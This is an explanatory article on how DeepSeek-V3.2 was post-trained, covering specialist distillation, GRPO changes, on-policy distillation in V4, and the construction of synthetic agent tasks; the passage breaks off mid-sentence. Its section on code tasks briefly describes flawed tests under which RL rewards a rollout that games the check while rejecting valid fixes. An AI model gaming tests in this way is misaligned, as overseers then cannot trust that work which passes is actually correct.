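# How DeepSeek-V3.2 was post-trained: specialist models, large-scale reinforcement learning and synthetic agent tasks

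## Training specialist models and merging them into one

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei et al., 2025), describes in unusual detail which models DeepSeek trained during post-training, in what order, on what kinds of task and with what rewards.

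Training a language model has two phases. In pre-training, a neural network processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters to predict each next one. The result is a base checkpoint, a saved state of the model that can continue almost any text but has had little practice at answering questions or fixing bugs. Post-training provides that practice through fine-tuning, in which the model imitates finished examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own attempts, called rollouts, and each receives a score, called a reward. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. In RL, researchers call the model a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. RL is easiest where a program can do the scoring, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the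 known result or by running code against tests.

V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the successor model, lists V3.2 as having 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

DeepSeek-V3.2 belongs to a line of models that began with DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) showed how much a model improves on hard problems when it writes out its reasoning before answering, a setting now called thinking mode. V3.2 starts from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, with one change to the architecture. DeepSeek first tested that change in V3.2-Exp, an experimental model released in September 2025.

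That change is sparse attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 instead scores the earlier tokens with a small, fast network and attends only to the 2,048 that score highest. Rollouts on hard problems run to tens of thousands of tokens, and sparse attention makes it practical to generate them in large numbers.

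V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp had the same post-training, so comparing them shows the effect of the new attention mechanism. Liu and colleagues found no substantial loss of performance on short or long texts. V3.2 kept V3.2-Exp's architecture and the outline of its post-training: train specialists, distil them into one model, and finish with a single stage of RL.

### From one base checkpoint to many specialists and back

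DeepSeek trains a separate copy of the V3.2 base checkpoint for each domain, using large-scale RL. The domains are writing, general question answering and six technical ones: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. ("Agentic" means that the model works over many steps with tools such as a search engine or a terminal.) Every domain covers both thinking mode and direct answers. Each specialist is a complete model, not one of the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model, though DeepSeek's V4 report uses "expert" for both.

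Liu and colleagues do not explain why they train a separate specialist for each domain, but they mention elsewhere that domains benefit from different training settings. Mathematics, for example, can do better with a weak penalty for drifting away from the starting model, or with no penalty. Separate runs allow the penalty, length limits and stopping point to be set for each domain, whereas a joint run has to compromise across domains.

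The specialists then write answers in their own domains, and the model that will become V3.2 trains on this text. Training one model on the outputs or probabilities of another is called distillation. For each domain, one set of models produces the long reasoning of thinking mode and another produces the direct answers. Liu and colleagues do not give the number of examples or say how they filtered them.

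A known weakness of distillation from finished text is that the student is trained only to continue what a specialist wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and the specialist's answers contain no examples of recovering from errors the specialist would not have made. RL helps because the student generates the rollouts itself.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which runs for thousands of steps. It is part of a post-training compute budget that is more than 10% of the pre-training budget. DeepSeek calls the stage mixed RL because it combines reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences. A network trained on these in sequence tends to lose earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against others for the same prompt.

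The rewards differ by type of task. Reasoning and agent tasks use a rule-based reward for the outcome, a penalty for length, and a reward for language consistency, which discourages the model from switching languages mid-answer. The length penalty is important because RL on outcomes alone lets a model raise its accuracy by reasoning at ever greater length.

For general tasks, where no rule can check the outcome, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model, a language model that judges each answer against a rubric specific to the prompt. Liu and colleagues do not say who or what wrote the rubrics, which model does the judging, or how DeepSeek weights the different rewards. For V4, DeepSeek had the policy model judge its own answers and used RL to train both its answering and its judging. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this required only a small set of human annotations.

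DeepSeek also trained a variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, to find out what longer thinking could achieve. Its RL used reasoning data only, with a weaker length penalty. DeepSeek added the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier project on mathematical proof, where grading must cover the argument as well as the final answer. The weaker penalty led Speciale to write more, averaging 77,000 tokens on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, compared with 42,000 for V3.2.

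### How much is lost in the merging

The case for this pipeline rests on Liu and colleagues' claim that models trained on the distilled data perform "only marginally below" the specialists, and that subsequent RL effectively removes the gap.

The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper gives no figures for either half of the claim. One table comparing the specialist, the distilled model and the final model in each domain would be enough. Without it, readers cannot tell which benchmarks DeepSeek used, or whether the gap is small on average but large in a domain such as agentic search.

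Even such a table would need careful interpretation, because the final model had thousands of RL steps after distillation, while the specialists had no further training. If the final model matches the mathematics specialist, distillation may have lost very little. It may also have lost a lot that the extra RL then made up for, in which case the specialist might have scored higher than the final model if given the same number of extra steps.

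Speciale is roughly what a reasoning-only model from the same line can do, and it beats V3.2 on all eight reasoning benchmarks where Liu and colleagues compare them. On one mathematics contest, HMMT February 2025, Speciale scores 99.2% and V3.2 scores 92.5%. Some of the gap comes from V3.2 being a generalist and some from its shorter reasoning, and the published scores can't separate the two effects. Speciale was also trained on the extra proof data. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to V3.2's length limit.

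DeepSeek's own next step is more informative. For V4 the company kept the specialists, trained them much as before, and dropped mixed RL entirely. In its place came on-policy distillation. The reason given in *DeepSeek-V4* is that this method in practice avoids the loss of performance "often encountered in traditional weight-merging or mixed RL techniques". (Weight-merging means combining the parameters of several models directly, for example by averaging them.)

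This seems at odds with the earlier report, which credited mixed RL with balancing the domains and closing the gap. The two don't directly contradict each other, since the remark concerns these techniques in general rather than V3.2 in particular, and DeepSeek gives no number or experiment that merges the same specialists both ways. Still, DeepSeek rebuilt a large part of its training system to make the switch, which would be odd if mixed RL had fully closed the gap. More likely, some gap remained in V3.2, or one opened as the number of specialists grew. V4 had more of them, partly because DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort.

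### On-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4

In on-policy distillation, specialist models act as teachers and correct text that the student model generates. Given a mathematics problem, the student generates an answer. At every position in that answer, the mathematics specialist computes a probability for each possible next token, and the training loss pulls the student's probabilities toward the specialist's. As in RL, the student trains on its own text, but it gets a correction at every token, whereas an outcome reward gives a single score for the whole answer.

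The loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the student gives them 50% each. The divergence is about 1.61 (in natural logarithms) with the student as *P* and the teacher as *Q*, and about 0.64 the other way round. Distillation papers call the version with the student first "reverse KL". It weights each disagreement by how often the student would choose the token, so it heavily penalizes a student that often chooses tokens the teacher rates as very unlikely. The penalty is smaller for a student that chooses only one of several good options.

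With *N* specialists, the objective in *DeepSeek-V4* is a weighted sum of such terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is the *i*-th specialist, and w_i is a weight that usually reflects the specialist's importance. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and did not publish the values of w_i alongside the formula. DeepSeek says it intends the student to learn from whichever specialist suits the task, although the formula, read literally, would also pull an answer about code toward the mathematics specialist. The training system is consistent with that intention, since it sorts training samples by teacher and keeps at most one teacher's output layer in a device's memory at a time.

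Earlier implementations estimated the divergence using only the token the student had chosen. They took the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's and used it as the reward in existing RL software. In the example above, that number is +0.68 half the time and −3.91 the other half. Its average is right (−1.61, the reverse KL with its sign changed), but any single sample is far off. DeepSeek's engineers report that this noise often makes training unstable, so they compute the divergence over the full vocabulary at every position, which gives 1.61 each time.

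The full calculation uses a probability for each of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, at every position and for every teacher. Storing them all would take too much space, even on disk. DeepSeek's system instead stores the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and reconstructs the probabilities from it when the student trains.

On-policy distillation can also fail, as Hong, Motwani and colleagues showed with much smaller models in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026). They trained students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using as teachers, in separate runs, a sibling of the same size that had been through RL and a larger model from the same family. The students gained a lot from the siblings but little from the larger models, even though the larger models scored higher on benchmarks. This mildly supports DeepSeek's design, since a specialist trained with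 RL from a shared base is close to being a sibling of the student.

The same experiments found a worse failure, in which the student's output degenerates. An update that brings the student closer to the teacher on its current text also changes the text it writes later. If the student then starts lines of reasoning that it cannot finish, the teacher's next corrections apply to text that they can no longer fix. Distilling from the teacher's finished text beforehand reduced the problem. In tests with Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this preparation alone improved accuracy only a little, but on-policy distillation after enough of it improved accuracy substantially.

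V3.2's distillation method may therefore still be useful as an earlier step in a pipeline that ends with V4's method. It is unclear whether V4's student model was first trained this way. DeepSeek describes the V4 pipeline as largely the same as V3.2's, except that mixed RL was replaced. However, its description of the distillation stage does not specify the student's starting point.

DeepSeek has kept full-vocabulary on-policy distillation as the last stage of post-training in V4.1-Flash, which it announced on 10 September 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). The process now uses over 40 teachers, according to the model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The best teacher for a domain may come from an earlier stage of development, and teachers may differ in architecture from the student. Teachers may therefore be less closely related to the student than the siblings that worked so well in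 the experiments by Hong and colleagues, and DeepSeek does not report separately how well abilities transfer from each kind of teacher.

DeepSeek has since returned to weight-merging, using it between RL runs for V4.1-Flash. It merged checkpoints that had trained with different agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) or different settings, and started the next run from the result. Its engineers report that this improved performance and shortened outputs. The merged checkpoints came from related runs, so the result does not refute the criticism of merging specialists in the V4 report, but it does suggest that whether the criticism applies depends on how different the models are.

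### Distillation from other companies' models

Distilling one's own models, as described above, is ordinary practice, but DeepSeek has also been accused of distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. It attributes over 150,000 of them, around 1%, to DeepSeek and says that request metadata led to specific researchers there.

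Some of the alleged requests would fit a pipeline like V3.2's. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to grade answers against rubrics, making it a reward model for RL, and to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer. In other prompts, it says, DeepSeek asked for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions.

Anthropic names no DeepSeek model and gives no dates for the campaign, so nothing in its statement ties this to V3.2. Rubric grading is a common technique, so its appearance in both places proves little. DeepSeek's report can't rule out a connection either, because it doesn't identify the model that judged V3.2's answers. The alleged volume is small for grading an RL run directly. If a run graded only 100 rollouts at each step, 150,000 gradings would last for 1,500 steps, and that figure covers all of the alleged uses together. It would be enough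 to help train or calibrate DeepSeek's own grader. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with DeepSeek and presents the campaigns as a reason for the chip export controls it has long supported.

DeepSeek appears not to have responded publicly. China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to American accusations of this kind, though not to Anthropic's figures. After claims about Moonshot's model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated this statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. On 9 September, after several US agencies had issued a joint advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless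 and threatened countermeasures, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run newspaper Global Times.

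## Running reinforcement learning at scale: the budget and four changes to GRPO

DeepSeek used RL twice in making V3.2, first to train each specialist and then in the mixed stage after distillation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's reasoning performance to the amount of compute used for RL and describes four changes to GRPO that kept training stable over thousands of steps.

### How large the budget was

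In the paper's introduction, DeepSeek says post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. In the results section, it makes the stronger claim that the RL budget alone exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. DeepSeek gives no GPU hours for post-training or RL, doesn't define the pre-training cost, and doesn't say whether the RL budget includes the specialists' RL runs.

DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 2.79 million GPU hours for that model's entire training on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. Ten percent of that gives a rough estimate of 280,000 GPU hours, or $560,000 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek uses in its cost estimates.

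The true figure could well be higher, because "more than 10%" is a minimum and the V3.2 base checkpoint had further pre-training after V3, including about 946 billion tokens for the switch to sparse attention. If DeepSeek meant 10% of that last stage alone, the figure would be only roughly 17,000 GPU hours, based on V3's rate of about 180,000 per trillion tokens. That is hard to believe, because R1 had already used far more.

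The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that making R1 from V3's base checkpoint took about 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000. That includes the trial model R1-Zero and is about 5% of V3's training cost. V3's own post-training took about 5,000 hours. If the 280,000-hour estimate is right, V3.2's post-training used nearly twice as much compute as R1's and 56 times as much as V3's.

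Other companies' disclosures are harder to compare with these figures. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with RL at the scale of pre-training. That is a far higher ratio of RL to pre-training than DeepSeek's, but it doesn't give GPU hours. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the RL framework behind its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 as built for "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same amount to the score. The largest RL job for that model used 4,096 GPUs to generate rollouts and 768 to update the parameters. Because generation takes so much of the compute, it is worth using separate, heavily optimized software for it, but that software causes several of the problems described below.

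DeepSeek reports only that V3.2's performance improved consistently over several months as the RL budget grew, and shows no scaling curve. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes curves in which coding benchmark scores rise with the number of RL steps, though the compute per step varies with the model and the length of its rollouts. That report attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better data and environments. The same may be true of V3.2, and a correlation over months of development can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better tasks.

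### The GRPO objective

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers instead, which saves a lot of memory, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. V3.2's training starts from this objective, which the training program maximizes:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{L_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\right]$$

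$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t})},\qquad \hat A_i=R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

For each question, the sampling policy π_old generates *G* answers, and answer *o_i* has |*o_i*| tokens. The objective averages *L* over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. Every token probability is conditioned on the question and the preceding text, but the notation omits this. The ratio *r* is a token's probability under the current policy π_θ divided by its probability under π_old. The advantage *Â* is the answer's reward minus the group average. The last term of *L* penalizes drift from π_ref, a frozen reference model that is usually the one RL started from. The coefficient β sets the strength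 of this penalty.

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The original GRPO also divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which would give +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing doubles the advantages when half of the answers are right and triples them when only one in eight is right, so it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. V3.2 leaves this division out. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty has an effect.

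The clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. With ε at 0.2, for example, a token in a right answer is no longer pushed up once it is 20% more likely than it was at sampling, and a token in a wrong answer is no longer pushed down once it is 20% less likely. But when a token in a wrong answer has become *more* likely, the downward push grows with the ratio, without limit.

### Stale rollouts and mismatched software

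If the rollouts came from exactly the policy in training, every ratio would be 1 and training would be "on-policy". In practice, training is partly off-policy. One reason is that DeepSeek saves time by generating a large batch of rollouts and splitting it into several smaller batches, with an update after each. By the second update, the remaining rollouts come from an older policy.

The other reason is that the inference engine that generates rollouts and the training engine that computes updates can assign different probabilities to the same token, even when they load identical parameters. Computers round as they add, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and the two engines use different orders.

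These small differences can ruin a training run by themselves. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. Its developers trained a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on mathematics and used each batch for only one update, which ruled out staleness. With the standard engine vLLM, the model improved at first, but after step 280 its score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the score reached 0.534.

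DeepSeek takes π_old directly from the inference engine, so the ratio *r* reflects both staleness and the software mismatch. The VeXact developers also tested this choice, using GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The training reward fell to about 0.4, while with VeXact it stayed around 0.93. When they recomputed π_old with the training engine instead, the reward eventually collapsed to nearly zero.

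DeepSeek's choice is not enough, probably because the training engine still computes the current probabilities and the gradient. Some updates then improve the model only when the training engine evaluates it. In the first ten steps of a similar run, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

### The unbiased KL estimate

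GRPO estimates the KL penalty from the one token sampled at each position, as early implementations of on-policy distillation did. The usual estimator, K3, uses the ratio *x* = π_ref/π_θ:

$$K_3=x-\log x-1$$

On-policy, the average of K3 is the correct KL divergence, but the average of its gradient is not the correct gradient. A change in the policy also changes which tokens it samples, and differentiating K3 alone ignores this. DeepSeek's correction multiplies K3 by the ratio *r*. The effect follows from two lines of calculus, since ∇*x* = −*x* ∇log π_θ and ∇*r* = *r* ∇log π_θ:

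$$\nabla K_3=(1-x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

$$\nabla(r K_3)=r\,(x-\log x-1)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta+r\,(1-x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=-\,r\log x\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

If the reference model gives a token 100 times the probability that the current policy gives it, the old gradient has a weight of 99, ignoring the sign, and the corrected gradient has a weight of about 4.6 (log 100) times *r*. If the token's probability has halved since sampling, *r* is 0.5 and the corrected weight is 2.3, but the old weight is still 99, so a few such tokens can dominate an update.

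Even with perfectly fresh rollouts, the old gradient equals, on average, the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy) rather than that of the intended penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference). Minimizing KL(reference ‖ policy) pushes the policy to give some probability to everything the reference model might write.

Other researchers have confirmed the algebra. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) identifies the same bias in GRPO's standard form, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same logarithmic weight. The correction is exact only for each token given the text before it, which still comes from the older policy. Correcting for whole answers would require multiplying the ratios of thousands of tokens, which would make the estimate extremely noisy.

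There is less evidence that the correction improves training. DeepSeek says it helps training converge stably but shows no comparison with the old estimator. Some indirect support comes from K2, an estimator equal to half the square of log *x*. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that K2's gradient is also unbiased on-policy. K2 was the most robust of three estimators in a Sudoku experiment in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), although the experiment applied them to whole sequences and to a different type of language model.

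*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical RL guide from November, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still has the problem. It recommends moving the KL penalty into the reward until software libraries adopt the ratio-weighted version.

The correction matters little in domains such as mathematics, where a weak KL penalty or none can work best. DeepSeek publishes no scores for that finding either.

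### Dropping failed answers that the model would no longer write

DeepSeek calls its second change off-policy sequence masking. It multiplies the clipped term of the objective by a mask *M*, which removes an answer's contribution if the answer did worse than average and the policy has since moved too far from it:

$$M_i=0\ \text{ if }\ \hat A_i<0\ \text{ and }\ \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}>\delta;\qquad M_i=1\ \text{ otherwise}$$

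If every token in an answer has become 10% less likely since sampling, the average in this formula is about 0.105. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps answers from crossing the threshold δ just because they are long. DeepSeek gives no value for δ with the formula. The KL penalty still applies to masked answers.

DeepSeek says it restricts masking to failed answers because a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes far from its current behavior can mislead it. The objective suggests two further reasons. Clipping limits the update from every token in a successful answer, but not from a token in a failed answer that has become more likely. A successful answer is also a useful example even if an older policy generated it, whereas making a wrong token less likely spreads its probability over all the other tokens, good and bad.

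According to DeepSeek, masking improved stability "in certain training scenarios" that would otherwise have been unstable, but the company doesn't say which ones or by how much.

Masking whole answers helped only slightly in tests of similar methods. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics to compare nine corrections. Masking whole answers raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 0.2 to 0.4 points over no correction, while their own method raised it by 1.3 to 3.8 points. Their method reweights each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, with a cap that tightens as the model's confidence in the token rises.

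*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* supports the same conclusion. Masking answers according to the mismatch between the engines gave higher rewards than masking them according to the ratio of current to sampling probability, which DeepSeek's rule uses. Adding a cap on individual tokens brought the results close to VeXact's.

Neither experiment tested DeepSeek's exact rule, because both also masked successful answers. But the results suggest that V3.2 might have gained from adding a correction for individual tokens. That may still not be enough on a long run. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), corrections of this kind sometimes only postponed the collapse, and the paper proposes adjusting the learning rate during training.

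### Reusing the sampler's experts and word choices

The other two changes, Keep Routing and Keep Sampling Mask, save decisions made during sampling and apply them again in training.

At each layer, a small network called a router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is picked. The token then passes through different parameters in training than in sampling, and the update changes experts that were not used to generate it. Keep Routing prevents this by recording the experts used for each token during sampling and forcing the training engine to use the same ones.

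DeepSeek calls this "crucial" for stability and has used it since the version of V3 released in March 2025. It publishes no comparison, but independent measurements support the explanation. Yu and colleagues found that in a model without experts, the two engines differed by little more than rounding error. In a mixture-of-experts model they sometimes differed sharply, and large differences became more common as the engines selected different experts at more layers.

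Keep Routing also adds little overhead. *T1* (2026) applies the technique to agents working in a computer terminal. For a model that uses 8 experts in each of 48 layers, it reports that the routing record takes 1.5 kilobytes per token, or about 48 megabytes for a rollout of 33,000 tokens, and slows generation by less than 3%.

The recorded experts become outdated as the policy changes, so *PR2* (2026) replays a prediction of the experts that the updated model would choose.

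Keep Sampling Mask corrects a mismatch caused by top-p sampling, a common way to avoid very unlikely tokens. The sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of *p*, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and *p* is 0.95, the sampler drops the third token and gives the others 62.5% and 37.5%. If the training engine then uses the original 60% and 36%, the ratio *r* is 0.96 for both tokens even though the policy hasn't changed. The off-policy mask would count this as drift. DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler dropped and drops them in training too, which brings the ratio back to 1.

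DeepSeek reports that top-p sampling combined with this mask keeps the model from mixing languages, but again gives no figures. *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses the simpler alternative of sampling from the full vocabulary, and the KL divergence between its two engines stayed around 0.001. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's is worth the added complexity. According to the same paper, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also replays the sampler's mask.

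For V4, DeepSeek addressed the cause of the software mismatch. *DeepSeek-V4* describes new low-level routines that give bit-identical results in training and inference, regardless of what else is in the batch, with little loss of speed. The routines apply the same principle as VeXact to a much larger model.

Staleness remains, and V4.1-Flash's training allows more of it to gain speed. The training system interrupts unfinished rollouts to update the model and then resumes them, so one answer can contain text from several versions of the policy. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how the system joins the expert choices recorded under each version and replays them in training. The system also limits the share of off-policy data and leaves the oldest tokens out of the loss.

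## Building tasks and environments for tool-using agents

RL on a mathematics problem needs only a question and a known answer. An agent task also needs an environment (working tools and data for them to act on) and usually a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent has completed the task. DeepSeek assembled 85,267 agent tasks for V3.2, but first it had to get the model to reason and use tools in the same rollout.

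### Reasoning between tool calls

DeepSeek already had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning. RL cannot easily teach a model to combine the two without initial examples of the combination, because GRPO gets no training signal when every rollout in a group fails.

DeepSeek's solution, called the cold start, relies on system prompts, which are instructions placed before a user's request. In the published programming example, one prompt instructs the model to reason before answering, and another describes a Python tool. A third combines the two by instructing the model to run code up to 20 times during its reasoning and to stop using tools once it presents the answer.

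The model follows the combined prompt only some of the time, but RL can work with occasional successes. For example, if 5% of rollouts succeed, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one success. *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't report the actual success rate or the number of cold-start examples.

DeepSeek also changed how long the model keeps its reasoning. R1 discarded earlier reasoning when the next message arrived, which saves space in a chat. For an agent, every tool result is a new message, so the model would have to work out its plan again after each step. V3.2 keeps its reasoning as tool results arrive and drops it only when the user sends a new message. The tool calls and their results stay in the context even then.

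This rule doesn't work with some agent frameworks, such as Roo Code and Terminus, which pass tool results to the model as user messages, so V3.2 loses its reasoning at every step. DeepSeek recommends turning thinking mode off with such frameworks, although that lowers V3.2's scores on DeepSeek's agent benchmarks by 1 to 11.5 points.

V4 supports a context of one million tokens, up from 128,000 in V3.2, and keeps all reasoning in tool-calling conversations, even after a new user message. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that frameworks like Terminus may still not benefit from the retained reasoning, and it continues to recommend turning thinking off for them.

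### Four kinds of task

| Task type | Tasks | Share | Environment | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | real | written by models |
| Code | 24,667 | 29% | real | extracted from existing material |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | real | extracted from existing material |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | synthetic | written by models |

Of the roughly 85,000 prompts, only the 4,417 general tasks use the 1,827 synthetic environments, an average of 2.4 tasks per environment. The other 95% of prompts use real tools, such as web search, code repositories and Jupyter notebooks (documents that run code), although these prompts did not come from actual users. The paper's introduction mentions over 1,800 environments alongside the prompt total, which makes the synthetic part sound larger than it is.

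To create search tasks, DeepSeek samples obscure but well-documented subjects from a large collection of web pages. One agent researches each subject and writes a question with a reference answer. Several other agents, with different checkpoints and system prompts, try to answer it. A checking agent, which can also search, keeps the question only if the reference answer is right and all the other answers are wrong.

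Questions about obscure subjects are harder to answer from memory, and using varied answering agents avoids questions that are hard for only one configuration. Checking the reference answer is essential, because a question that every agent gets "wrong" may have a wrong answer key. But every stage of the pipeline is based on V3.2, so the checker may miss the same errors as the question writer, and DeepSeek publishes no error rate.

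DeepSeek also adds requests from its existing helpfulness data for which searching improves the answer. A generative reward model scores these against rubrics.

**Code.** DeepSeek collected millions of GitHub issues, each paired with the code change that resolved it. It used rules and a language model to keep only pairs with a reasonable description, a related fix and tests. An agent then installed the software and ran the tests. DeepSeek accepted the resulting environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before.

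This check shows only that one correct solution passes. Other correct solutions may still fail and wrong ones may pass, and both problems are common in tasks of this kind. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark also built from GitHub issues, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task from a public training set in which a program's help text omits an option. The obvious fix is to add the option to the text that a function prints. The original developer also made the function return the text, and the test checks the returned value. When a judge model tried the obvious fix, it corrected the help text but received zero reward. RL would reward a rollout that happened to return the text and treat equally good fixes as failures.

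**Code interpreter.** The model solves problems in mathematics, logic and data science by running code in a Jupyter notebook. DeepSeek gives few other details about these tasks.

For general tasks, an agent builds the environment. It starts with a task category, such as travel planning, and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that has a command line and a search tool. It collects data, stores it in a database and writes functions that serve as the task's tools. It then proposes a simple task and writes one program that solves it and another that verifies a solution.

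The solving program may use only the tools and ordinary logic, with no direct access to the database, so a model with the same tools can also solve the task. If the solution fails verification, the agent revises either program until the solution passes. The agent then makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs and adding tools where needed.

### The trip-planning task

DeepSeek publishes one of these tasks. A user starting from Hangzhou wants an itinerary for 1–3 October 2025, with a city, a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction for each day. No city, hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and everything must be in that day's city. On the second day, the price of the hotel determines the other limits:

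| Hotel price per night | Restaurants | Attraction ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 800 yuan or more | both rated at least 4.0, under 350 yuan in total | under 120 yuan |
| 500–800 yuan | at least one rated 4.0 or higher | under 180 yuan |
| 200–500 yuan | at least one rated 3.2 or higher | no limit |

Suppose the database has ten cities, each with 10 hotels, 10 attractions and 20 restaurants. There are then 10 × 10 × 20 × 19 = 38,000 ways to fill a day in one city and 720 ways to choose three different cities in order, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible itineraries. To check one, the verifier reads 15 entries, confirms that 12 places are in the right cities, looks for repeats and applies one row of the table.

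The task is easier than the count suggests because the rules hardly connect the days. A model can fill the first and third days with almost anything, then look for a cheap hotel and one decent restaurant for the second. Much of the work is gathering facts, since none of the 15 tools can search by price or rating.

The rules are also unclear for some hotel prices, since exactly 500 yuan falls into two rows and 150 yuan falls into none. The verifier has to apply one reading of the rules, and a model that reads the request differently may get no reward for a reasonable plan. The agent's own solution might not reveal the problem, because the same agent wrote the verifier.

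### The pass@100 filter

This process produced thousands of tasks. DeepSeek then ran RL on them with V3.2 and kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts (a non-zero pass@100).

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the task survives the filter with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being kept. A task it solves 5% of the time is almost certain to be kept, and one it solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance.

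The filter removes impossible tasks and those whose verifier rejects everything, along with some valid but very hard ones. It doesn't remove tasks whose verifier accepts wrong answers, because these are easier to pass. DeepSeek doesn't say how many tasks it discarded.

### Are the tasks hard, and do the skills transfer?

To test the difficulty, DeepSeek gave 50 randomly chosen general tasks to V3.2-Exp, which it had used to create the tasks, and to three closed models:

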